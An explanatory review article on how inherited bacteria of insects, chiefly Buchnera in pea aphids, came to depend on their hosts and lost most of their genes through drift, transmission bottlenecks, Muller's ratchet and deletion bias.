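# Genome reduction and lost autonomy in the inherited bacteria of insects

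## Bacteria that insects inherit (to 1995)

The pea aphid, *Acyrthosiphon pisum*, is a green insect a few millimetres long that lives on the sap of peas, clover and related plants. Some of its cells hold large numbers of one species of bacterium, *Buchnera aphidicola*. The aphid inherits these bacteria from its mother and passes them to its daughters. In *Partitioning of symbiotic bacteria between generations of an insect*, Humphreys and Douglas (1997) used the amount of bacterial DNA to estimate that a pea aphid carries 10 to 20 million *Buchnera* per milligram of body weight. Nobody has found *Buchnera* living outside aphids, and an aphid that loses its *Buchnera* has few or no offspring.

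An endosymbiont, or symbiont for short, is an organism that lives inside the body or cells of another, its host. Like the pea aphid, more than a tenth of insect species rely on bacteria inside their cells to develop and survive, according to *Developmental Origin and Evolution of Bacteriocytes in the Aphid–Buchnera Symbiosis*. Cockroaches, carpenter ants and tsetse flies all have such bacteria. The German mycologist Anton de Bary brought the word "symbiosis" into biology in the nineteenth century. Scientists use the word for a stable association between different species, whether or not either benefits, as Bonfante (2026) points out in *Symbiosis is woman*.

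A gene is a stretch of DNA that carries the instructions for one product, usually a protein. An organism's genome is all of its DNA, and biologists measure bacterial genomes in kilobases (kb), or thousands of DNA letters. The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, a relative of *Buchnera* that can live on its own, has a genome of about 4,600 kb. Moran (2001) reports in *The Coevolution of Bacterial Endosymbionts and Phloem-Feeding Insects* that the *Buchnera* of the pea aphid has a genome about a seventh that size, with about 640 kb and 590 genes. Its ancestors evidently had most of the genes it now lacks.

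### What each partner supplies

Animals build their proteins from twenty amino acids but can make only about half of them. They have to obtain the rest, called essential amino acids (ten in aphids), ready-made.

Aphids feed only on phloem sap, the sugar-rich fluid in which plants transport sugar. An aphid that has tapped a single phloem vessel can draw on nutrients from the whole plant without moving. The sap also contains free amino acids, but these are mainly a few of the non-essential ones. Moran compared the composition of sap from various plants with that of aphid protein and found that the sap supplied less of most essential amino acids than an aphid needs to grow. An animal living on this diet alone would run out of some amino acids while having to excrete a surplus of others.

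When the diet of the green peach aphid (*Myzus persicae*) is short of essential amino acids, its *Buchnera* bacteria supply seven of the ten, according to *A Review of Artificial Diets for Aphids*. The *Buchnera* of another aphid, the greenbug (*Schizaphis graminum*), have an unusual arrangement of genes that fits this role. The genes that limit the rate of tryptophan production sit on plasmids, small rings of DNA separate from the main chromosome. Each plasmid carries four copies of these genes in a row, and the bacterium has four such plasmids for every chromosome, giving sixteen copies per chromosome. A bacterium would have little use for so much tryptophan for its own growth, and Moran interprets the extra copies as an adaptation that helps the host grow and reproduce.

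Researchers also considered whether *Buchnera* helps the aphid by recycling its waste nitrogen. Douglas (1998), in *Nutritional Interactions in Insect-Microbial Symbioses*, concluded that recycling matters little to the aphid's nutrition, whereas experiments had shown that *Buchnera* supplies essential amino acids.

The aphid gives the bacteria sugar. Insect hosts in general also provide their symbionts with many other nutrients and protect them from environmental stresses, according to *Mom Knows Best*, a review of how animals pass on microbes.

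### From mother to embryo

*Buchnera* lives in bacteriocytes, large aphid cells specialised to house it. Each bacteriocyte holds thousands of bacteria, wrapped in membranes that the aphid produces. The bacteriocytes form an organ, the bacteriome, which lies next to the ovaries.

That position matters for inheritance. For most of their life cycle, aphids reproduce without mating, and their unfertilised eggs develop inside the mother. Each ovary tube contains a row of embryos at successive stages. Early in an embryo's development, one of the mother's bacteriocytes expels some of its bacteria, which lose their surrounding membrane on the way out, as *Ontogenetic differences in localization of glutamine transporter ApGLNT1 in the pea aphid* describes. The bacteria enter the embryo through an opening at its rear end, where a large cell with many nuclei engulfs them. New membranes then divide this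 cell into the embryo's own bacteriocytes. Entry is somewhat selective. In experiments reported in *Vertical Transmission at the Pathogen-Symbiont Interface*, embryos did not take up a laboratory strain of *E. coli*.

Biologists call the passage of symbionts from mother to offspring vertical transmission. Mitochondria, the parts of animal and plant cells that release energy from food, also descend from bacteria and, in most animals, pass from mother to offspring. Lynn Margulis argued in the 1960s that the ancestors of mitochondria were free-living, entered another cell and gradually lost their autonomy, keeping only a small part of their DNA. Bonfante recounts that several journals rejected her manuscript before one accepted it. The sequencing of mitochondrial DNA later supported this argument. Mitochondria therefore give researchers an older and much more advanced case to compare with *Buchnera*.

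### Buchner's microscope and the first removals

The German biologist Paul Buchner (1886–1978) made the study of inherited symbionts into a field. He began studying them in 1911 and continued for about half a century. Sapp's *Paul Buchner (1886–1978) and hereditary symbiosis in insects* lists his books, including *Tiere als Mikrobenzüchter* ("animals as breeders of microbes", 1960), whose title presents the animal as the one in charge.

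Buchner and his colleagues used the light microscope to document the bacteriomes of aphids at length. Microscopists also noticed that some aphids carried additional bacteria that others of their species lacked, as Kucuk, Trendle and colleagues (2025) recall in *Ecological Mercenaries*. Aphids can live without these bacteria, called facultative symbionts, but every pea aphid needs *Buchnera*. Microscopy could not show what kind of bacterium *Buchnera* was, or what the insect would lack without it.

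Researchers used antibiotics to remove the bacteria and find out what the insect would lack without them. Griffiths and Beck (1974) were early to try the drugs on the pea aphid, in *Effects of antibiotics on intracellular symbiotes in the pea aphid, Acyrthosiphon pisum*. By the time Douglas reviewed the field, it was clear that aphids without their bacteria grow poorly and produce few or no offspring.

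In such experiments, the drug may harm the insect directly or reduce its appetite. In *Aphid Feeding, as Influenced by Disruption of the Symbiotic Bacteria*, Wilkinson and Douglas (1995) gave pea aphids the antibiotic chlortetracycline for the first five days after birth, which disrupted their bacteria. The aphids could still feed from broad bean plants, so an inability to feed does not explain the results.

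Direct poisoning is harder to exclude, but later experiments make it less likely. *Host plants and obligate endosymbionts are not the sources for biosynthesis*, a study of where aphids get their alarm scent, used either tetracycline or rifampicin to remove *Buchnera* from the green peach aphid. Tetracycline stops bacteria from making proteins, while rifampicin blocks the step before, copying genes into RNA. Clearing the bacteria took 12 to 14 days on the drug followed by ten days on a normal diet; after only five days on the normal diet, some remained. Treatment stopped all reproduction in both this species and the cotton aphid (*Aphis gossypii*). The experimenters waited until the insects had been off the drug for days, and two drugs with different targets cleared the same bacteria, so the loss of *Buchnera* is the simplest explanation for the sterility.

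*Effects of Endosymbiont Disruption on the Nutritional Dynamics of the Pea Aphid* reports that pea aphids treated with rifampicin weighed less than untreated ones and lost the ability to reproduce. They contained less protein and more fat, roughly as expected of an animal with plenty of fuel and too few amino acids. But their sugar and glycogen also fell, which a shortage of amino acids does not explain as directly.

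### A bacterium that nobody could grow

Nobody has managed the opposite experiment, which is to keep *Buchnera* alive without an aphid. This long held back research on the bacterium's genes, because the usual methods began with a pure culture. Ishikawa, in *Progress in Research on Symbiotic Microorganisms of Insects*, credits the polymerase chain reaction with removing the obstacle. The technique makes many copies of a chosen stretch of DNA, so a researcher can read a bacterium's genes from a sample of insect tissue.

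The most important gene at first was the one for 16S ribosomal RNA, part of the machinery bacteria use to make proteins. All bacteria have this gene and it changes slowly, which makes it useful for working out distant relationships. Unterman, Baumann and McLean (1989), in *Pea aphid symbiont relationships established by analysis of 16S rRNAs*, cloned and sequenced it from two symbionts of the pea aphid. Both symbionts belonged to the same large division of bacteria as *E. coli*, but they were distinct from each other.

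Two years later, Munson, Baumann and Kinsey (1991), in *Buchnera gen. nov. and Buchnera aphidicola sp. nov.*, gave the main symbiont its scientific name. The genus is named after Paul Buchner, and *aphidicola* means "aphid dweller". They described a round or slightly oval cell, 2 to 5 thousandths of a millimetre across, which divides in two like other bacteria and has no flagella, the filaments with which many bacteria swim. They also wrote, "Cannot be cultivated outside the host." A new bacterial species needs a type, a reference specimen to which the name belongs, and this is normally a living culture. Because *Buchnera* could not be cultured, its type is the symbiont found in the bacteriocytes of the greenbug, according to *Buchnera aphidicola Munson et al. 1991*, an entry in LPSN, a register of bacterial names.

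The failure to grow *Buchnera* in culture is, on its own, weak evidence that it cannot live outside aphids. Microbiologists cannot grow a great many bacteria, sometimes only because they have not found the right conditions. Inherited symbionts as a class were once hard to culture, but Kucuk and colleagues report that researchers have now grown two of the aphid's facultative symbionts, *Serratia* and *Fukatsuia*, in pure culture. Better evidence came from *Buchnera*'s ancestry.

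### Matching family trees

If aphids pass *Buchnera* only from mother to offspring, then whenever one aphid species splits into two, the bacteria split with it, and a family tree of the bacteria should have the same branches in the same order as a family tree of the insects. If the bacteria even occasionally moved from one aphid species to another, or survived in soil or on plants and then infected new hosts, there would be visible mismatches between the two trees.

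Munson, Baumann and colleagues (1991), in *Evidence for the establishment of aphid-eubacterium endosymbiosis in an ancestor*, sequenced the 16S genes of symbionts from 11 aphid species in four families and found that all the symbionts came from a single ancestor. Moran and colleagues (1993), in *A Molecular Clock in Endosymbiotic Bacteria Is Calibrated Using the Insect Hosts*, then found that the bacteria's evolutionary tree completely matched the aphids'. Eleven species can form more than 650 million different trees if every branching point splits in two, so a complete match is very unlikely to be due to chance.

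The match also allowed them to date the association. Bacteria leave few usable fossils, but if the two partners split at the same times, an aphid fossil that dates a split among the insects also dates the corresponding split among their bacteria. The differences that have built up in the bacterial gene since then give a rate of change, which was 1 to 2 per cent per 50 million years. The rate was similar in different *Buchnera* lineages, as it must be to serve as a clock. Applying it to the oldest split in the tree gave a minimum age of 160 to 280 million years for the association. They checked the method by dating the separation of Asian and American species in one group of aphids. The result was the early Eocene or before, around 50 million years ago, which agreed with an earlier hypothesis based on where the insects live.

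The range is wide because the rate is uncertain by a factor of two. Moran's 2001 review gives more cautious dates, placing the common ancestor of these aphids at 100 to 200 million years ago and the start of the association at 100 million or more. "More than 150 million years" is therefore a fair reading of the 1993 estimate but somewhat too firm for the 2001 one. Even 100 million years would mean more than a billion bacterial generations inside aphids.

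A comparison of distantly related aphids could still miss transfers between close relatives, which would hardly alter the large branches of the tree. Moran describes two later tests. The first used 15 species of a single aphid genus, *Uroleucon*, which feed on plants of the daisy family. Different species sometimes share a plant, and parasitic wasps that attack them might carry bacteria from one to the next. The aphid and *Buchnera* trees still matched, with no sign of a transfer. The second test compared *Buchnera* genes with the aphid's mitochondrial genes within one species, *Uroleucon ambrosiae*. Those had also descended together. Moran concluded that *Buchnera* has completely lost the ability to live outside its hosts, to invade new ones, or both.

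A recent test with different methods gave broadly the same result. Özdemir, Çağatay and Guz (2026), in *Integrating Host Phylogeny and Bacterial Detection Patterns Reveals Contrasting Associations*, collected aphids around Ankara and compared the insect and bacterial trees by shuffling the pairings 9,999 times. The real pairings fitted far better than chance (p < 0.0001), although some individual pairs did not fit the pattern. Each tree was based on a short stretch of one gene, 402 letters for the aphids and 577 for the bacteria, and the deeper branches of the bacterial tree had weak support. The mismatches may therefore be errors in the trees, so they are not good evidence that *Buchnera* has moved between species.

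### An unequal dependence

A symbiosis is obligate for a partner that cannot survive or reproduce without the other. Douglas describes the symbiosis between aphids and *Buchnera* as obligate for both, and the removal experiments and matching trees support this. An aphid lineage that lost *Buchnera* and acquired no substitute would end with the sterile generation. *Buchnera* passes to new hosts only through aphid embryos, so its lineage ends when its aphids stop reproducing. Natural selection among aphids therefore favours bacteria that feed their hosts well. Moran notes that a mutant which multiplied faster and provided less might spread inside one insect, but other aphids would outcompete its carriers.

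*Buchnera* depends more on the aphid than the aphid does on it. Green peach aphids without *Buchnera* had no young, but *Host plants and obligate endosymbionts are not the sources for biosynthesis* reports that they lived about as long as untreated ones, though the lifespan of cotton aphids did change. *Buchnera* has no known way of living outside an aphid. The aphid also provides the cells the bacteria live in and the membranes around them. As a young aphid grows, the number of its bacteria rises closely in step with its body size.

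The partners also differ in whether they have replaced each other. Most aphid lineages have kept *Buchnera*, but *Vertical Transmission at the Pathogen-Symbiont Interface* notes rare cases in which another microbe has replaced it. Replacement seems to have happened in related insects too. Scale insects, whiteflies and other sap-feeders have bacteria from several different branches of the bacterial tree, and Moran takes this as a sign of many separate infections, some of which may have displaced older symbionts. There is no comparable case of a *Buchnera* lineage leaving its aphids for another host, which would have made the aphid and *Buchnera* trees match less closely.

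*Buchnera* has nevertheless persisted for at least 100 million years, and its cells exist in enormous numbers wherever aphids feed. But it descends from a bacterium that could live by itself, and it now has a fraction of that ancestor's genes and cannot live outside aphids. The ancestors of mitochondria lost even more of their independence in a similar way, and few people would now call a mitochondrion an organism. It is therefore unclear what exactly has survived in a lineage that can live only inside another.

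## Why inherited bacteria lose genes (from 1996)

The matching family trees showed that *Buchnera* had stayed inside aphids for at least 100 million years, but didn't explain why it had lost most of its ancestor's genes. Natural selection might have favoured the losses, if a smaller genome helped a bacterium live inside a cell, or it might have become too weak to prevent them. Moran (1996), in *Accelerated evolution and Muller's rachet in endosymbiotic bacteria*, found signs of weakened selection in the genes the bacteria still had.

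### Harmful changes in the remaining genes

Moran compared the 16S ribosomal RNA genes of five groups of endosymbionts that had each independently begun living inside animals. In all five, the gene had changed faster than in free-living relatives, and in *Buchnera* it had changed nearly twice as fast.

She also compared protein-coding genes in *Buchnera* with the same genes in the enterics, a group of mostly gut-dwelling bacteria that includes *E. coli*. Cells read these genes in three-letter words, most of which stand for an amino acid. GAA and GAG both stand for glutamic acid, so a mutation from one to the other is synonymous, meaning it leaves the protein unchanged. A mutation from GAA to GTA is nonsynonymous because it replaces glutamic acid with valine. Many nonsynonymous changes make a protein work less well, and in a large population natural selection removes most of the harmful ones.

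A higher mutation rate alone would increase synonymous and nonsynonymous changes in the same proportion, but Moran found an unusually large share of nonsynonymous changes in *Buchnera*. *Genome-Wide Functional Divergence after the Symbiosis of Proteobacteria with Insects* later measured the difference by comparing two *Buchnera* strains with each other and *E. coli* with *Salmonella*, pairs that had separated at about the same time. The *Buchnera* pair had 5.1 times as many nonsynonymous changes as the free-living pair, but only 3.3 times as many synonymous ones. So mutations probably build up faster in *Buchnera* for some reason unrelated to selection, and selection also removes fewer of the harmful ones.

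Moran's explanation was genetic drift, the change in the frequency of gene variants by chance. A bacterium with a slightly harmful mutation leaves slightly fewer descendants on average, but in a small population chance easily outweighs this difference. The mutation can then spread until every member of the population carries it, at which point geneticists call it fixed.

She also considered whether selection had favoured the DNA bases A and T, in which *Buchnera*'s genome is unusually rich. Its proteins have also accumulated amino acids whose codons contain many of these bases. If selection had favoured A and T themselves, it should have changed synonymous sites most, because changes there do the least damage, but the extra changes were mainly nonsynonymous. A tendency for mutations to produce A and T, combined with weak selection against the results, explains this pattern better.

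It is harder to rule out that life inside an insect makes most genes less important, which would relax selection even in a large population. But *Buchnera*'s genes for making essential amino acids, which aphids need, also evolve unusually fast. Many of the changes in its ribosomal RNA also make the molecule less stable. A general weakening of selection explains both findings more easily than a reduced need for many individual genes.

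### Genes that the host makes unnecessary

Some gene loss does not require a small population. An aphid cell gives *Buchnera* steady surroundings and a supply of nutrients, so genes that a free-living bacterium needs to find food or survive bad conditions become useless. Bacteria with a mutation that breaks one of these genes do no worse than the others. *Evolution of small prokaryotic genomes*, a review of the possible causes, starts from this point, although it describes the mechanisms of genome reduction as "far from established".

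Population size does not change how fast mutations become fixed if they have no effect on survival or reproduction. In a population of *N* bacteria, such a mutation starts in one bacterium and has a one-in-*N* chance of becoming fixed, or spreading to all of them. But *N* bacteria produce *N* times as many mutations as one bacterium. The two effects cancel, so useless genes break down at the rate at which mutations damage them.

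That can explain the loss of flagella, which a bacterium enclosed in an insect cell hardly needs, but it less easily explains the loss of DNA repair genes, because the bacterium still has to copy its DNA accurately. Selection should have preserved those genes unless something had weakened it.

### How few bacteria found the next generation

An adult aphid contains many millions of *Buchnera*, but the population is effectively small because the bacteria in each new aphid descend from the few that entered it as an embryo. This narrowing is called a transmission bottleneck, and variants that don't pass through it disappear from that line of aphids.

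Mira and Moran estimated in 2002 that about 1,800 *Buchnera* cells enter each egg. *Ultra-accurate sequencing reveals an extreme transmission bottleneck in a deep-sea clam symbiosis* (Mirchandani, Pepper-Tunick and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this figure with a much lower genetic estimate, an effective population size of only 10 to 20 within an aphid. This is the size of an idealised population in which drift would be as strong as in the real one. To get the genetic estimate, researchers bred lines of pea aphids in which each insect carried two closely related variants of *Buchnera*. They then sequenced DNA from successive generations and tracked the proportions of the two variants, which fluctuate more by chance in smaller populations.

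The two estimates are compatible. The bacteria that enter an embryo come from one of the mother's bacteriocytes, and many may be close relatives with the same mutations. Counting them separately would exaggerate how much variation passes to the embryo.

In an idealised population of size *N*, drift removes 1/*N* of the genetic variation in each generation. With an effective size of 15, drift would remove half the variation within a line of aphids in about ten aphid generations. As a rule of thumb, selection can reliably act on a difference in reproductive success only if it is larger than 1/*N*. Within a single line of aphids, a mutation that reduces *Buchnera*'s reproductive success by 1 or 2 per cent per aphid generation therefore behaves almost as if it were harmless.

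The clam study shows that a tight bottleneck is not enough to produce a tiny genome. Mirchandani and colleagues examined the bacteria of one deep-sea clam, *Calyptogena magnifica*, which lives around hot vents and depends on symbionts that obtain energy from sulphur. They used two very accurate sequencing methods to find rare variants, kept the 20 that both detected, and ran simulations to find the bottleneck size that best explained how common these variants were. They estimated a bottleneck of about eight bacteria per clam generation, with a range of 1 to 17. This is a rough figure from a single animal, but it is at least as low as the estimate for aphids.

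Although the clam and its symbiont have been together for an estimated 70 to 80 million years, the symbiont still has about 1,200 kb of DNA, nearly twice as much as *Buchnera*. Mirchandani and colleagues think that clam symbionts occasionally move between hosts and exchange DNA, whereas *Buchnera* does neither.

### Muller's ratchet

Free-living bacteria sometimes take up DNA from other bacteria and insert it into their own chromosome, a process called recombination. A bacterium with a damaged gene can acquire a working copy this way. *Buchnera* in one line of aphids never meet those in another, and they have lost most of the genes for recombination. Once every *Buchnera* in a line carries a harmful mutation, the line can recover only if another mutation reverses the damage or makes up for it.

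The geneticist Hermann Muller recognised why populations without recombination build up harmful mutations. At any time, some members carry fewer harmful mutations than the rest. *Mutational Meltdown in Primary Endosymbionts* describes how, in a small population, all of these members can fail to reproduce by chance. The minimum number of harmful mutations carried by any member then rises by one. Sooner or later the group that now has the fewest also dies out, and the minimum rises again. Because the minimum hardly ever falls, biologists call the process Muller's ratchet.

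The mathematician John Haigh worked out in 1978 how many individuals to expect in the least-mutated group:

*n*₀ = *N* exp(−*U*/*s*)

Here *n*₀ is the number of individuals in the least-mutated group, and *N* is the number in the whole population. *U* is the average number of new harmful mutations per individual per generation, and *s* is the fraction by which each mutation reduces an individual's reproductive success. The formula assumes that all the mutations are equally harmful, that population size is constant, and that mutation and selection are in balance.

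Suppose that each generation brings one new mutation for every ten individuals (*U* = 0.1) and that each mutation reduces reproduction by 2 per cent (*s* = 0.02). At balance, the average individual carries *U*/*s* = 5 more mutations than the least-mutated ones, so it reproduces about 10 per cent less. The least-mutated group loses about 10 per cent of its offspring to new mutations, but its higher reproduction offsets this loss and keeps its size steady. The group makes up exp(−5), or about 0.67 per cent, of the population, which is about 7 individuals in a population of 1,000 and about 670,000 in a population of 100 million.

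On average, each of the seven leaves one descendant without a new mutation, but some leave none and others leave two or three. If these numbers vary at random, the chance that all seven leave none is about one in a thousand in any generation. But the group also grows and shrinks by chance, and once it is down to two individuals, the chance of losing both in the next generation is about one in seven. The smaller population therefore soon loses its least-mutated group. In the larger one, chance changes the size of the group by only about 0.1 per cent per generation, and selection restores its size long before it can disappear.

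A large population gives less protection against milder mutations. If each mutation reduces fitness by 0.5 per cent instead of 2 per cent, *U*/*s* is 20, and even a population of 100 million has fewer than one individual in the group on average. The population then accumulates mutations steadily, though each does little harm. This is why Moran's argument concerned mildly harmful mutations.

It is not obvious which population counts as *N* for *Buchnera*. The effective size is 10 to 20 within one aphid. Across all aphids it is about a million, according to *The Evolution of Bacterial Genome Architecture*, although nobody had directly measured the mutation rate used in that estimate. The same review gives a range of a million to a billion for most bacterial species, based on their genetic diversity, which puts *Buchnera* near the bottom. Because the effective size is far smaller within a single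 line of aphids, the ratchet should turn quickly there, but how much of the damage lasts depends on competition between lines.

### Why broken genes disappear

A mutation that disables a gene leaves its DNA behind as a pseudogene, so a genome could in principle fill up with pseudogenes without shrinking. Mira, Ochman and Moran argued in 2001 that bacterial genomes shrink because mutations delete more DNA than they insert. Selection normally works against deletions of useful DNA, but it no longer preserves a gene that has stopped working, and deletions gradually remove it.

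Free-living bacteria have the same bias, but they also gain genes from bacteria other than their parent cell, a process called horizontal gene transfer. Over time, these gains can balance their losses. *Buchnera* cannot replace the genes it loses, so the bias steadily shrinks its genome. *Evolution of small prokaryotic genomes* likewise attributes small genomes and the abundance of A and T to biases in mutation rather than to any advantage for the bacteria.

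Deletions can also remove genes that still work. Moran and Mira (2001), in *The process of genome shrinkage in the obligate symbiont Buchnera aphidicola*, compared the genomes of *Buchnera*, *E. coli* and several relatives, and estimated that their common ancestor had 2,425 genes, of which *Buchnera* keeps 564. The surviving genes lie in 153 blocks of 1 to 34 genes that keep the ancestral order. *Buchnera* lost 503 genes from inside these blocks and 1,403 from the stretches between them.

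The missing stretches were sometimes long and often contained neighbouring genes with unrelated functions. If selection had removed unneeded genes one at a time, their position on the chromosome should have mattered little. Moran and Mira concluded that large deletions had become fixed soon after the bacterium became dependent on its host. A gene could therefore disappear because it lay next to others the bacterium no longer needed. Most of the lost DNA repair genes came from the stretches between blocks, which may explain how *Buchnera* lost functions that would still have been useful.

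A long gap today could have come from a single large deletion or a series of small ones. A large deletion does explain how useful and useless genes could disappear together. In a large free-living population, selection would soon eliminate a bacterium that had lost a useful gene in this way. But with only 10 to 20 effective founders in each generation, such a bacterium could have become the ancestor of all the *Buchnera* in a line of aphids, provided that the aphids survived.

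### Fast decay, then very little change

*Buchnera* began living in aphids too long ago for anyone to observe its early gene losses directly. Early gene loss is easier to study in the genus *Sodalis*. *Sodalis praecaptivus* is free-living, while close relatives have become inherited symbionts of tsetse flies, lice, weevils and other insects. Some of these relatives became symbionts recently enough that their genomes are still large but full of pseudogenes. Comparing them with *S. praecaptivus* shows what those pseudogenes looked like when they worked.

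Symbionts of scale insects, sap-feeding relatives of aphids, show the same early stage in a different branch of bacteria. In *Parallel evolution of Bacteroidota as long-term endosymbionts of insects*, Choi, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimated that 26 to 27 per cent of the genes in two large symbiont genomes were pseudogenes. The lowest share among the 21 genomes they examined was 2 per cent. Young symbionts seem to collect these broken genes faster than deletions remove them. One exception is *Walczuchella*, which has 10 to 27 per cent pseudogenes despite having only about 300 kb of DNA and a long history in its hosts.

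The *Buchnera* genome later became largely stable. *50 Million years of genomic stasis in endosymbiotic bacteria* (Tamas, Klasson and colleagues, 2002) compared two complete *Buchnera* genomes from aphids whose ancestors had separated 50 to 70 million years earlier. Neither genome had gained a gene since then, and no part of either chromosome had moved. The genomes of *E. coli* and *Salmonella* had changed more than 2,000 times as fast in gene content and order. Tamas and colleagues linked this stability partly to the loss of phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria and can move DNA around.

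Researchers then sequenced a third *Buchnera* genome, from an aphid more distantly related to the first two, and found its genes in nearly the same order. Most of the genome shrinkage must therefore have happened before these aphid lineages separated. It had slowed greatly by then, but Tamas and colleagues had also found that individual genes were still breaking down and disappearing, while DNA letters changed throughout the remaining genes.

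*Comparative genomics of the primary endosymbiont Buchnera aphidicola in aphid hosts* compares 72 *Buchnera* genomes and confirms that "stasis" describes gene order better than gene content. Gene order was extremely stable, with only a few rearrangements, but only 256 of the 684 genes found in at least one genome were present in all of them. The study also reports some gene gains, but these are doubtful because it compared each branch with the genes shared by the other branches, not with a reconstructed ancestor. A gene that several branches had lost could therefore look like a gain in the one that kept it.

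### Competition between hosts

One reason for the slowdown is that fewer useless genes remain after the first losses. Another is competition between aphids, which also keeps *Buchnera* feeding its hosts. If a gene loss leaves an aphid short of essential amino acids, her line dies out and the bacteria with that loss die out too.

According to *Extended genomes* (Hurst, 2017), selection on symbionts that pass only through mothers favours whatever increases the number of daughters that carry them. Selection acts against the loss of a gene if the loss leaves the aphid with fewer offspring, regardless of whether the gene would have been useful to a free-living bacterium.

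Selection can be weak inside each aphid and still effective across many of them. Drift easily fixes a mutation among the bacteria of a single aphid, but aphids that carry it must then compete with very large numbers of aphids that do not. This competition removes a mutation only if it harms the host. A change in *Buchnera* that reduces an aphid's reproduction by a tenth will disappear quickly, while one that barely affects the aphid may remain.

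*Stochasticity, determinism, and contingency shape genome evolution of endosymbiotic bacteria* offers some evidence of such a brake in symbionts of lice related to *S. praecaptivus*. For each symbiont, it divided the rate of nonsynonymous changes by the rate of synonymous ones across the 297 working genes that all these bacteria have kept. The ratio is close to 1 if selection removes few of the changes to a protein and close to 0 if it removes most of them. If the ratchet had continued at full speed, the ratio should have stayed high or risen as the genomes shrank. Instead, the ratio was lower in symbionts that had changed more overall, which also had smaller genomes. The amount of change accounted for about 81 per cent of the variation in the ratio.

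The straightforward interpretation is that selection strongly protects the last genes left in a small genome because neither bacterium nor host can do without them. However, recent mutations can also inflate the ratio in a lineage that has changed little, because selection has not yet had time to remove the harmful ones. This would produce part of the same pattern without stronger selection.

The trend is less clear in the symbionts of scale insects. Choi and colleagues found an average ratio of about 0.15 for the 114 genes shared by all 21 genomes, so selection still removed most changes to those proteins. But the highest average, 0.28, was in *Cerorastrobacter*, which has the most reduced genome of the 21. Selection between hosts evidently slows the damage, but these results do not suggest that it always gets stronger as a genome shrinks.

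### Could losing genes be an advantage?

Some bacteria under effective selection also have small genomes. According to *The Evolution of Bacterial Genome Architecture*, *Prochlorococcus*, a free-living marine bacterium with a small genome, is the most abundant species on Earth, with an effective population size of at least 1.5 billion. In a population that large, selection can act on tiny advantages. Under the genome streamlining hypothesis, such bacteria have lost genes because copying less DNA saves energy and scarce nutrients.

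In 2012, Morris, Lenski and Zinser proposed a related idea, the Black Queen hypothesis, to explain why losing a useful gene can benefit a bacterium. They named it after the queen of spades, which players of Hearts try to avoid. Some bacteria perform functions that also benefit their neighbours. A cell that loses such a function saves resources and still gets the benefit, as long as enough neighbours continue to provide it. *Prochlorococcus*, for instance, lacks an enzyme for breaking down hydrogen peroxide and relies on other microbes to remove this poison from the surrounding water.

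An endosymbiont also has a neighbour, its host, that supplies many things the bacterium would otherwise have to make. The Black Queen hypothesis therefore resembles the idea that a host makes some symbiont genes unnecessary, but it treats losing them as an advantage in itself rather than merely harmless. A symbiont with less DNA might also copy its genome faster and outgrow the others inside the same host.

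The gain from losing a single gene, however, is probably too small for selection to act on. An average bacterial gene is about 1 kb long, or 0.02 per cent of a genome the size of *E. coli*'s. *Buchnera* needs around 15 rounds of doubling to grow from 1,800 cells to the many millions in an adult aphid. Even if copying DNA were the only thing that limited its growth, losing one gene would give an advantage of well under 1 per cent per aphid generation. With an effective population of 10 to 20, selection can reliably act only on advantages of at least 5 to 10 per cent or so. On the same generous assumption about growth, a deletion of 50 kb could give an advantage of about 12 per cent, so streamlining might have helped to fix some of the largest early deletions. But each *Buchnera* cell today contains 50 to 200 copies of its chromosome, which would be unexpected if saving DNA were a strong advantage.

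Streamlining also does not explain the other changes. If selection were efficient enough to favour the loss of single genes, it should also have removed many of the nonsynonymous mutations that Moran found, and young symbionts should not have accumulated so many pseudogenes. Ineffective selection combined with deletion bias is the better explanation for the genome as a whole, because it accounts for both the damage and the shrinkage.

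Selection inside an aphid can still be strong when the difference between two bacteria is large enough. In the experiment with lines of pea aphids that carried two variants of *Buchnera*, one variant sometimes had a selective advantage as high as 0.5 per aphid generation. In one pair, temperature determined which variant outcompeted the other, and that variant was also better for the aphids. In another pair, a new mutant spread quickly at both temperatures because it competed well with other *Buchnera* rather than because it helped the aphids, on which it had no detectable effect in the laboratory.

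*Dynamics of a recurrent Buchnera mutation that affects thermal tolerance* describes a one-letter deletion in the stretch of DNA that switches on *ibpA*, a gene for a protein that protects cells from heat. The deletion makes pea aphids much less tolerant of high temperatures. In laboratory colonies at 20 °C, it became fixed far more often than expected by chance alone, so selection must have favoured it under cool conditions. The same mutation keeps appearing in wild aphids but seldom becomes common, presumably because hot days harm the aphids that carry it.

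Selection can therefore favour the loss of a function, although one deleted letter explains little about how *Buchnera* lost well over a thousand genes. Nor is fast evolution in these bacteria all due to drift, since a mutation that helps its carriers outcompete other bacteria inside each aphid will spread whether or not it improves the symbiosis. *Random Genetic Drift and Selective Pressures Shaping the Blattabacterium Genome* similarly argues that drift, selection and physical limits on which changes are possible all played a role in *Blattabacterium*, the inherited symbiont of cockroaches. It argues in part that populations recover much of their variation by growing quickly after a bottleneck. Rapid growth limits further losses and gives new mutations time to arise, but it cannot bring back a gene that none of the founders carried.

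### The same losses in separate lineages

If these causes follow from how the bacteria live, unrelated bacteria should lose genes in much the same way once they enter insects. Scale insects allow a good test because different groups have acquired new symbionts several times. Choi and colleagues studied 41 species from 16 families. They assembled 21 genomes of symbionts from the Bacteroidota, a large division of bacteria separate from the one that contains *Buchnera* and *E. coli*, and built family trees of the insects and the bacteria.

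The evolutionary trees of the bacteria and insects matched only within three groups of insects, where the bacteria had evidently descended with their hosts for a long time. Choi and colleagues concluded that Bacteroidota had become long-term symbionts of scale insects at least ten separate times. Some of the surviving associations probably began 60 to 160 million years ago, while others look much younger.

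Mismatched trees could also mean that established symbionts had moved from one scale insect to another. Choi and colleagues consider this less likely, partly because the bacteria are at such different stages of genome reduction. A symbiont with a tiny genome could not have given rise to one with a large, decaying genome without regaining lost genes. But almost all the symbionts' close relatives in the bacterial tree also live in insects, so some of their ancestors may have had a looser association with insects before becoming permanent symbionts. Finding free-living relatives would help to settle where the symbionts came from.

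The 21 genomes range from 174 to 1,604 kb and contain 170 to 1,773 protein-coding genes. Choi and colleagues grouped matching genes across all of them. The larger genomes contained 54 to 94 per cent of these groups and the smallest only 17 to 28 per cent, with losses in every category of function. The order of the losses is inferred from different lineages at different stages, since no single lineage was followed over time. Genome size alone is also not a reliable guide to age. *Rastrobacter* has an intermediate genome of 714 kb, but it is already nearly as densely packed with working genes as the smallest ones.

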